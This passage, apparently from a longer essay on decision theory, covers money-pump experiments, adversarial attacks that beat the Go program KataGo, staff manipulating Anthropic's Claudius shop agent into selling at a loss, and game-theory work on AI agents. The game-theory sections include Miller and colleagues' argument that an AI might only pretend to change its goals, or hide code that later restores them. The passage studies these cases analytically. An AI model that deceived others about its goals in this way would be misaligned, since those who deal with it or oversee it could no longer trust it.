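None of these results shows that people came to obey the axioms in general. A better test would money-pump people who show preference reversals and then offer them Allais's gambles, which involve a different axiom and no prices. People who had acquired a single utility function would choose consistently among those gambles too, while people who had only learned to price long shots lower might not. Arkes and colleagues knew of no study that had used arbitrage even on other well-known kinds of preference reversal, such as those that appear when people judge two items together and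 then separately.

Some reversals may also be random errors by people with stable preferences. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier data and found that a model of stable preferences with random errors fits very well when participants have a financial incentive to state their true prices. If so, people learn from the pump to answer more carefully. That care could fade when nothing is at stake, although the spillover to hypothetical lotteries suggests that it doesn't fade immediately. Chu and Chu concluded that their participants' learning was lasting, but they only tested whether it lasted from one pair of bets to the next.

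### Markets with nobody working the pump

Most people encounter prices in ordinary markets, where nobody puts them through a cycle of trades. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) reports an experiment in which groups of five people sold bets in repeated auctions. The person who asked the lowest price sold the bet and received the second-lowest price. In the first round, people's prices contradicted their choices in 29 of 60 pairs, and 27 of these reversals were of the usual kind. By the fifth round there were 18 reversals, split almost evenly between the two kinds. The market seems to have removed a bias and left only random error.

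Loomes and colleagues suspected that the auction itself had lowered prices. People tend to move their asking price towards the last market price, which was low because it was the second-lowest of five asks. Asking prices for the $ bet vary widely, so they can fall the most, and when they fall the usual reversals disappear even if nobody has become more rational.

They therefore used auctions in which the middle offer set the price, with 175 students in 33 trading groups. Each auction ran for six rounds, and afterwards the students chose between the bets. The number of reversals went from 59 in the first round to 61 in the last with selling prices, and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. The students did learn something over the same rounds, because the gap between what they asked for a bet and what they would pay for it narrowed considerably.

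Loomes and colleagues also explain why a market may not correct errors. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a woman who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £6, she doesn't buy, and if it is £2, she buys the bet for less than it is worth to her. She loses money only when the price falls between £3 and £5, whereas in the money pump a person loses money on every reversal.

In a 2003 field study of a sports card market, John List found that the gap between people's buying and selling prices was smallest among those who had traded most. A person with such a gap is still coherent in Nau and McCardle's sense, and an arbitrageur can't exploit it. Exploitation therefore can't explain why the gap is smaller among experienced traders, though the finding is often taken as evidence that markets make people rational. The comparison also doesn't show that experience was the cause, since people who hate parting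 with their cards may never become frequent traders.

List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, dealt with the second problem by giving market experience to some of their more than 380 participants, who were aged 6 to 18. They then checked whether each person's choices could come from a single ranking. A child fails this test by, for example, picking bundle A when bundle B costs no more, and later picking B when A is cheaper. Market experience made choices more consistent. Because not everyone complied with the plan, the study only puts limits on the size of the effect.

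This is better evidence of a broad change than the arbitrage experiments, because the test covers choices among goods and doesn't depend on the price of one type of bet. But it concerns trading in general and doesn't isolate the effect of being exploited. An earlier paper, List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, also found that market outcomes converge even when the buyers are irrational, much as Gode and Sunder's random programs would suggest.

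Experience does not remove every inconsistency. In 2002 List found that even professional sports-card dealers made the "more is less" mistake when valuing sports cards. In this mistake, adding something to a bundle makes people value the bundle less.

### The missing victims

Arkes and colleagues looked for people whom inconsistency had harmed. They found 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and circular preferences, but none showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversal and the principle it violates, only four tested whether reversals harmed people, and these were the arbitrage experiments described above. Another 200 publications concerned people who change their choice between two options when a third becomes available, and none showed that this harmed them.

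They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied named ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rules of probability, but nobody tried to exploit them.

Inconsistency may still be harmful despite the lack of evidence, according to the review. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to need testing, or left studies that found no harm unpublished. The search also covered only a particular kind of loss, the money pump. A hotel guest who overpays for parking every year would not count, even though they keep losing money to the same mistake. Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competitive markets offers another reason why victims might be scarce.

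Arkes and colleagues go further and suggest that in many areas incoherence may be unrelated to how well people do. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about the accuracy of a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of a person's estimates was not correlated with how close they were to the scientific evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. At least in this case, an adviser would have helped more by supplying the correct figures than by checking that the estimates agreed with one another.

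The review also cites an experiment in which more than 800 people answered 72 questions about money, risk and delay. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did not. But earnings are a poor measure of whether inconsistency harms people by their own standards, because a perfectly consistent person may prefer $50 today to $60 next month and so earn less.

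Loomes and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the absence of money-pump victims. Outside the laboratory, they argue, only confidence tricksters run transparent money pumps, and most of us are safe from them because we ignore strangers who come to the door or send unsolicited e-mails. Participants in the arbitrage experiments couldn't do this because they had agreed in advance to accept the trades. They also saw a clear loss within minutes of giving the answers that caused it. A person who can refuse a suspicious offer has much less need to make their preferences consistent, and someone who loses money slowly, through many unrelated purchases, may never find out which of their preferences caused the loss.

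## Adversaries who search for an agent's weaknesses

A con artist who fails with one person usually moves on to another, but an adversary with a particular target can study it, change the offer and try again. The harm from an inconsistency in an agent's preferences therefore depends on who else is around and how hard they are looking for weaknesses. The inconsistency is harmless until somebody exploits it or a run of bad luck has the same effect. Bales argues that there is no benefit in being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation.

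### What an exploiter needs

Suppose an AI agent that buys printers for a company has circular preferences among three printer models and will pay £10 for each swap to a model it prefers. A supplier who takes it through all three swaps makes £30, but only under certain conditions.

- The supplier has to know about the preferences. A few swaps among hundreds of ordinary purchases would be easy to miss.
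- The supplier has to want to use them. One who hopes to sell to the company for the next ten years may prefer to keep its trust.
- The supplier has to be able to provide the trades. In an example from Bales, an AI has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, and nobody can take advantage of them without access to the mineral. The agent must also have nowhere better to trade, since competing suppliers would bid the profit away.
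- The supplier has to go round the circle many times before the agent or its owner notices. A single £30 would hardly pay for the trouble.

Omohundro's driver wasted fuel without anyone exploiting them. But as Bales points out, such losses give an agent a reason to fix only the preference loops it is likely to encounter by chance. An adversary could choose any loop to exploit, so the case for complete consistency depends mainly on adversaries.

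### Comparing the loss with the price of a repair

Multiplying the conditions together gives a rough expected loss for one year:

expected loss = *k* × *w* × *t* × *n* × *L*

Here *k* is the probability that somebody discovers the inconsistency, *w* is the probability that the discoverer wants to exploit it, and *t* is the probability that they can then supply the trades. *n* is the average number of times they complete the cycle of trades before someone stops them, and *L* is the loss per cycle. A repair is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents.

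Suppose the repair costs £500 in engineer's time (all the numbers in this example are invented). If nobody is looking for loops, the agent loses money only when ordinary price changes lead it through one. With a 0.5% chance of that happening once in a year, the expected annual loss is 0.005 × £30, or 15p.

Now suppose a supplier is looking for the loop. It has a 50% chance of finding it, a 90% chance of wanting to use it and a 40% chance of being able to supply the trades, and it completes the loop 40 times before the company notices. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 40 × £30 = £216. This is more than a thousand times the earlier figure, but the company would still do better to leave the agent as it is.

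The supplier can take at most 40 × £30 = £1,200 from this company. If finding the loop costs £2,000, a sensible supplier will not start, and *k* falls to almost zero. An agent can therefore be quite safe even among many people willing to exploit it, as long as its weaknesses are expensive to find and not very profitable to use.

### Other ways to take the money

Even a successful repair may not save the company the whole £216. Bales observes that people who take advantage of others seldom do it by exploiting the structure of their victims' preferences. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power, and states threaten force. An agent that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to all of these, and an adversary who can no longer exploit its preferences may switch to another method. If the printer supplier could make 80% as much by lying about print quality, removing the loop would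 save the company only £43.

Bales does not conclude that immunity is worthless, because some exploiters will have no good alternative. This qualification may matter more than it seems, because lying about a printer is fraud and the buyer can check the claim. A money pump uses trades the victim willingly accepts on honest terms, so there may be nothing to check and nobody to prosecute. How much an adversary gains by switching to deception will vary, and I know of no reason to expect 80% rather than 20%.

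Bales suggests that AI will become consistent mainly where people could exploit it. If so, adversaries that can find weaknesses people cannot, including other AI systems, will still have openings. He leaves open how different it might be for an AI to be exploited by another AI rather than by people, and mentions that an adversary could obtain a system's source code.

### Targets that can be copied

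Software differs from people in ways that change several terms of the formula. Most obviously, thousands of customers can run the same agent. A supplier who finds one loop can use it against all of them, so £2,000 seems a small amount to spend on the search.

| Expected loss in a year | Nobody looking | A supplier looking for loops |
|---|---|---|
| One company | £0.15 | £216 |
| 1,000 companies with identical agents | £150 | £216,000 |

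The £500 repair is now worth making in one of the four cases. Copies also help the defender, because the developer pays for the repair once and can send it to everyone. If the companies share information and withdraw the agent after a combined total of 40 turns of the circle, the expected loss falls back to £216. An adversary would then want to attack all the companies at once.

Probing a program is also easier than probing a person. In the money-pump experiments with preference reversals, many people changed their answers after losing for a round or two. A model with fixed weights does not learn this way unless it keeps notes or somebody retrains it, so an attacker can make a thousand attempts against the same agent. If the attacker has a private copy, the owner may never see the failed attempts. An attacker who has the model's weights can also calculate how each small change to an input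 will alter the output.

The developer can run the same search first, with the same copies of the agent and better access. Whether the developer or the adversary would have the advantage is hard to work out from first principles, but researchers have measured it in the board game Go.

### A Go program with a hidden weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it, unless the group encloses enough safe space to survive. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human professional. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores what might follow. More search steps per move make it stronger.

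Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They assumed that an attacker could run KataGo on any position but could not read its weights, and that KataGo would not change. Anyone who can download or buy a copy of a program is in this position. The attacking program trained by repeatedly playing a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

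The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as though it had already won. It lost because the scoring rules in use did not count areas containing enemy stones. When KataGo played without search, the attack won 99.9% of games. Developing the attack took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

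The team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the patched program. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a closed loop, then captured the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

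More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the loop attack still won most games. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs.

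Keeping the weights secret would have given little protection. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and did much better. Playing by hand on a public server, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. However, an attack trained on the latest KataGo did not work well against a much earlier version, so variety among versions gives some protection that identical copies lack.

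Go players had been using KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. We should therefore be careful about what we infer from the absence of money-pump victims in the research on people. Inconsistency may be harmless, or nobody may have searched seriously for ways to exploit it.

### Repairs that held until somebody trained a new attacker

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's official training run started from positions in which the loop attack was already under way. The change worked well against the original attacker, which eventually won none of 50 games against a newer version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer versions, and it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

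Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was training on many more loop positions, which later versions of KataGo had already done. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's did, in case KataGo had missed loops because it processed positions too locally.

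| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions (December 2023) | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on loop positions (May 2024) | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained loop attacker | 512 | 81% |
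| Transformer network | Adapted loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first row's attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it will take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture, and by then the attacker has brought one of its dead groups back to life.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the one that won 81% of games took less than 5% as much computing as the defender's whole training. In the terms of the printer example, the defences made the search take more effort without making it hopeless. That may be enough to deter a thief who is after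 money, but it would not deter a rival who gains a great deal from a single win.

More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with conventional ones in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original loop attacker, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But these were old attacks, and KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good against old attacks. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. That is a gain in ordinary play, and only a new attacker could show whether it extends to loops.

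In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. He explains that the network relies on rules of thumb about which enclosed spaces keep a group alive, which work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. People also make mistakes with these groups at first, but they usually grasp the idea after a few examples. The network needs a great many examples, and there are too many combinations to cover them all.

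### A blind spot is different from a circular preference

None of this shows that KataGo has incoherent preferences. It lost because it was wrong about which stones were safe, much as Omohundro's bird mistook its reflection in a bumper for a rival. The sudden drops in KataGo's estimated chance of winning don't prove that its beliefs were inconsistent either, because a coherent forecaster can be badly surprised. It would be incoherent if it could predict which way its forecast would move.

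In these results, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wins can form a circle like this, as they do in rock, paper, scissors, without any player having circular preferences.

The Go research shows that competition does not remove all of a system's faults. KataGo competed constantly during training, and every loss counted against whatever had caused it, but the loop weakness survived. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way rarely leads a program to explore positions that both misjudge. If training can leave this weakness in the one skill it was meant to perfect, I expect it to leave many inconsistencies that never lose a game.

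The repairs were also narrow. KataGo learned to handle the loops it had seen but kept losing to variations that a human would find no harder. A developer who fixed an agent's vulnerabilities to money pumps one at a time might get a similar result. Omohundro's explicit utility function would at least be a general cure for incoherence in theory, but getting a neural network to follow one reliably may be no easier than teaching it to handle loops.

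Tseng and colleagues suggest two approaches that fit the formula fairly well. One is to find more efficient methods of generating attacks, so that developers can train against many more of them. The other is to update the program while an attacker is still probing it, so that the attacker would no longer have the advantage of a fixed target.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Losses in trade are closer to the original argument than losses at Go. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a version of its language model Claude, named Claudius. The model's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff.

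Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, was good at finding suppliers, but the shop lost money over time. Staff discovered that they could talk Claudius into selling things at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius because the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

The tungsten trade looks like a money pump, but the shop's preferences may have been consistent. Suppose, with made-up prices, that the shop pays a wholesaler $80 for a cube, sells it to an employee for $20 and is then ready to order another. It loses $60 each time and ends up where it began. If it cared only about money and cubes, its preferences would be inconsistent. But a shopkeeper who thought a happy customer was worth $60 could make the same trades with consistent preferences. Claude's instructions mentioned only profit, but its training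 as a helpful assistant may well have taught it to care about pleasing people.

The second explanation seems more likely. The technology news site The Decoder concludes that AI agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly and lack business sense. The staff just asked, argued and persisted, without needing a clever sequence of offers. The blue blazer was a false belief, unrelated to preferences. A cleaner test for inconsistency would leave out the persuasion. One could offer the shop cubes at various prices through an automated form, with no customer to please, and see whether it would still sell for less than it was willing to pay.

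The diagnosis matters because the two faults need different fixes. Making Claudius more coherent might only have led it to give cubes away consistently. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped these losses immediately, even if its other preferences stayed incoherent. Much the same rule let Gode and Sunder's random traders do nearly as well as business students.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened machines in New York and London. It also gave the shopkeeper software for keeping track of customers, according to MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own account. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Because the models, the tools and the number of machines all changed over the same period, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

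The Decoder reports that the shop was now profitable but could still be manipulated, and still made legal errors and erratic decisions. A business can tolerate these flaws if the losses stay small relative to its sales, as most shops tolerate some shoplifting. But the people looking for weaknesses here were colleagues having fun. Strangers who could make a living by using the same tricks on thousands of identical shops would have reason to look much harder.

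## Military and strategic rivalry

Armies have even more reason than thieves to search for weaknesses, because a single weakness in an enemy's defences can decide a battle. Omohundro's *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) argues that military and economic pressures are driving the development of autonomous systems, and that designers will want these systems to be approximately rational. His earlier work described systems that repair their own irrationality, whereas here the designers make them rational.

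Part of the pressure on AI systems is to act quickly. A system that waits for a person's approval can act only as fast as that person, and an incoming missile may not leave enough time for that. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), Omohundro says this pressure is strongest in military conflict. He cites a 2010 US Air Force report predicting that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems. The need for speed is a reason to take people out of the decision, but a fast system could still be inconsistent. Omohundro bases his argument for consistency on the choices a missile defence system has to make.

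### When to fire an interceptor

In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro asks the reader to imagine designing Israel's Iron Dome. Each interception takes two interceptor missiles at $50,000 each. Many of the incoming missiles cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that they will probably land in a field. Interceptors also sometimes fail. The system should therefore fire only if

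*q* × *p* × *H* > $100,000

Here *p* is the chance that the incoming missile will hit something, *H* is the harm it would then do, in dollars, and *q* is the chance that the interception works.

Suppose *q* is 0.9. Firing at a missile with a 1% chance of doing $2 million of harm prevents only $18,000 of expected harm, so the missile is not worth stopping. If the missile instead has a 20% chance of doing $5 million of harm, firing prevents $900,000 of expected harm and is well worth it.

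Suppose the system weighs harm against cost inconsistently. It fires at one missile to prevent $40,000 of expected harm and lets another through when firing would have prevented $300,000. The opposite choices would have used the same number of interceptors and prevented $260,000 more expected harm, including deaths and injuries. When interceptors are scarce, the cost of using two of them is the harm they could have prevented later, which may be far more than $100,000. The system still needs a single value for two interceptors, much as the hospital administrator needed a single price for a life.

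This gives designers a good reason to make a weapon consistent about the choices it was built for, but much less reason to care about consistency elsewhere, and a fixed threshold may be all the weapon needs. The pressure also depends on the designers' foresight. Wars are rare and there are few armies, so a badly designed system could stay in service for decades before an enemy exposed it.

A consistent rule can also be easy to exploit. An attacker who knows the threshold could send $500 rockets that each look just dangerous enough to trigger the launch of two interceptors, and save its best missiles until the defender runs out of interceptors. The defender would spend 200 times as much as the attacker without violating any axiom.

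### Opponents who predict the defender

Omohundro's slide on arms races in a 2014 talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, lists three ways to compete: act faster, act smarter and be confusing. Game theory explains why confusion helps. Suppose a defender can protect either a city or an airfield each night, and an attacker can strike one of them. The table shows the harm done, in millions of dollars.

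| | Attacker strikes the city | Attacker strikes the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects the city | 0 | 3 |
| Defender protects the airfield | 9 | 0 |

If the defender always protects the city, the attacker will learn this and strike the airfield every night, doing 3 units of harm. Suppose instead that the defender protects the city with probability *p*, choosing at random each night. A strike on the city then does 9 × (1 − *p*) of harm on average, and a strike on the airfield does 3 × *p*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

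9 × (1 − *p*) = 3 × *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4

The expected harm is now 2.25 whatever the attacker does. The attacker must also randomize, and should strike the city only a quarter of the time because the defender usually protects it.

An agent that strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to either option alone normally violates independence, but the defender doesn't, because its randomness changes what the attacker can do. Choosing the mixed policy therefore maximizes its expected utility. Someone who watched the defender for a few nights might still think it inconsistent, since it would protect different targets in identical circumstances.

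The randomness has to be real, because an attacker with a copy of the defender's program and the seed for its random number generator could work out every choice in advance.

### Threats that work because they are irrational

Unpredictability doesn't always help. Suppose a state owns an island that is worth 5 to it, and a rival is thinking of seizing it. If the rival took the island, the state would lose 8 in all by fighting to recover it but only 5 by giving it up, so its best choice would be to give it up. A rival that foresees this will take the island. But if the state is visibly certain to fight, and the rival would lose more from fighting than it would gain from the island, the rival will stay away and the state will lose nothing.

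*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces this idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed how a decision rule can be valuable as a commitment. The commitment is risky because the rival may sometimes attack anyway, and the state then loses 8 each time instead of 5. In this example, the commitment is worth making only if it deters more than three in eight attacks.

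A state that fights for the island after losing it acts against its material interest. But if it values revenge highly enough, it prefers to fight anyway, and its preferences can still satisfy all four axioms.

### Selection for goals other than one's own payoff

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered a way of studying which preferences evolution would favour. In models of this kind, agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but how fast each type of agent spreads depends on its material payoff. An agent may care about revenge or fairness, for example, even though its survival depends only on money.

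Suppose two countries sell oil at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no production costs. If both maximize revenue, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If country 1 also takes pride in its output, it might act as if every unit brought in an extra 3. If country 2 knows this, it will cut its production to avoid pushing the price down too far. Country 1 then produces 6 units, country 2 produces 3 and the price is 3. Country 1 earns 18, more than when it cared only about revenue, and country 2 earns 9.

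A much smaller bias shows why this works. If country 1 acts as if each unit brought in an extra 0.3, it produces 4.2 units and country 2 produces 3.9. Had country 2 stayed at 4 units, the bias would have lowered country 1's payoff by only 0.04, because a small deviation from the best output barely reduces the payoff. Country 2's cutback adds 0.42. Heifetz and colleagues call the loss the direct effect and the gain the indirect effect. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of it helps the player who has it. Selection that rewards material payoffs will therefore not make the population converge on payoff maximizers. Their theorem applies to games where players can vary their actions continuously and see each other's preferences.

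Heifetz and colleagues present this as a challenge to Alchian's and Friedman's view that firms that survive competition act as if they maximized profit. It also means that someone can gain by using a delegate whose goals differ from theirs. A company could therefore have a reason to give its AI negotiator goals that differ from the company's own.

When both sides have such biases, both can end up worse off. In the oil example, selection among different degrees of pride settles at the level where each country acts as if every unit it produced brought in 2.4 more than it does. Each then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had any pride.

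*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains why such a population may not last. A new type could behave like everyone else towards outsiders but cooperate with its own kind. Two countries of this type could recognize each other, produce 3 units each and earn 18. But their rule is more complicated, so the simpler preferences may survive if complexity is costly enough.

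These results depend heavily on whether agents can see each other's preferences. If country 2 doesn't know about country 1's pride, it will keep producing 4 units. Country 1 will then produce 5.5 and earn 13.75, less than it would earn without pride. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when agents can't observe their opponents' preferences, every stable outcome could also arise among agents who maximize their own payoffs.

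They also found that even a rare signal can upset such an outcome if it fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this does not happen when the signal is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. For AI, this suggests that occasionally seeing a rival's source code could matter more than constantly receiving vague clues.

Every type in the model of Heifetz and colleagues maximizes a utility function, including the biased ones. Selection changes what the agents want without making them less coherent. Someone who expected competition to leave agents that want only resources would mispredict their behaviour.

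### AI systems that edit their goals to bargain better

An AI that could rewrite its own goals would not need selection to change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends Omohundro's exception for credible threats. It argues that an AI would probably want to change its utility function under three conditions: it expects a better result by the standards of its present utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. An AI powerful enough to ignore all other agents would not have this reason to change.

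In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has edited itself to hate any share below $80, and the other can see this, the other does best to accept $20. If both have edited themselves this way, they get nothing.

Honesty has a similar drawback. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when its castle is destroyed and 2 when its fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2.

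An AI can also change itself, one step at a time, into something it would originally have hated. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it was coherent throughout and each change was an improvement by its standards at the time. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original goals would reject, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

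Under extreme competition, these edits could change almost all of an AI's utility function. Suppose many AIs have the same technology, can't agree to limit their rivalry, and die if they fall slightly behind. If partners favour whichever AI gives the most weight to treating them well, each AI has to keep raising that weight. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, but stress that this is only a possibility, since there may be no single best utility function. An aggressive AI does well against passive ones, but two aggressive AIs ruin each other, so a mixture of aggressive and passive AIs could persist.

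The argument is entirely theoretical, and it assumes that other agents can verify a change of goals. An AI would do better still if it only pretended to change, or hid a program that would later restore its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect other AIs to know this and to look for evidence that is hard to fake. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's preferences from its weights, so an AI's rivals would have to judge it mostly by its behaviour.

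In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs that could read each other's code. Some agents had instructions to be cooperative, some to be deceptive and some just to maximize their payoff. In a coin-collecting game, the payoff maximizers tended to take over from almost any starting mixture. Letting programs read each other's code therefore doesn't always favour goals other than maximizing payoff, although this experiment tested only two alternatives.

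### Repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn about each other from past behaviour. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

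Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability *p*, and the opponent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3/*p* points on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is one half or less. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 points on average and defection earns 14. With a 75% chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 5.33.

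Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both, against 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which won 31%, resembled Tit for Tat but could break out of cycles of retaliation, and it switched to defecting against opponents that seemed random or hostile.

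Knight and colleagues found that Axelrod's original field was especially favourable to Tit for Tat. When they added many newer strategies, or made moves go wrong at random, several lesser-known entries did well. No strategy is best against every opponent. For example, Tit for Tat earns 3 points a round against a program that always cooperates, when it could earn 5 by defecting.

Language models have since entered similar tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, and told the models to maximize their total score. After each of four rounds of matches, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

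| Copies at the end (each started with 2) | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Bayesian program | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The Bayesian program was the closest to an explicit expected-utility maximizer. It kept a probability for each of four strategies its opponent might be using, updated these by Bayes' rule and played the best response to the most likely one. It did best when matches were long, but died out when matches lasted little more than one round, perhaps because it had no time to learn. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which is Tit for Tat with a defection on the first move, did well in these short matches without any such calculation.

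In the shortest matches, Gemini cooperated only 2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 96%. Gemini averaged only slightly more points per move over the tournament, 2.21 against 2.17, but came to make up most of the population. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between strategies may be due to chance.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used newer models and 500 runs for each condition. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in a population of twelve until only one attitude remained. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models had the standard prompt.

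| | 4 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If selection had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection worked strongly against aggression when there were no errors. Errors weakened this effect, probably because one mistaken defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation. With errors, aggression took over most of the populations in which it began as the majority, but slightly less often than it would have by chance. Aggression was more successful with other prompts. When Claude criticized and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive attitude's share of wins in balanced populations without errors rose from 2% to 23%.

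Results also vary with the models and the rules. *Not a Monolith* (2026) repeated this design with models from four Chinese companies and found differences between them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) modelled 512 users who copied whichever AI assistants had performed well. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models led to worse outcomes for the group as a whole. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), letting agents talk to each other drove out deceptive agents and favoured benevolent ones.

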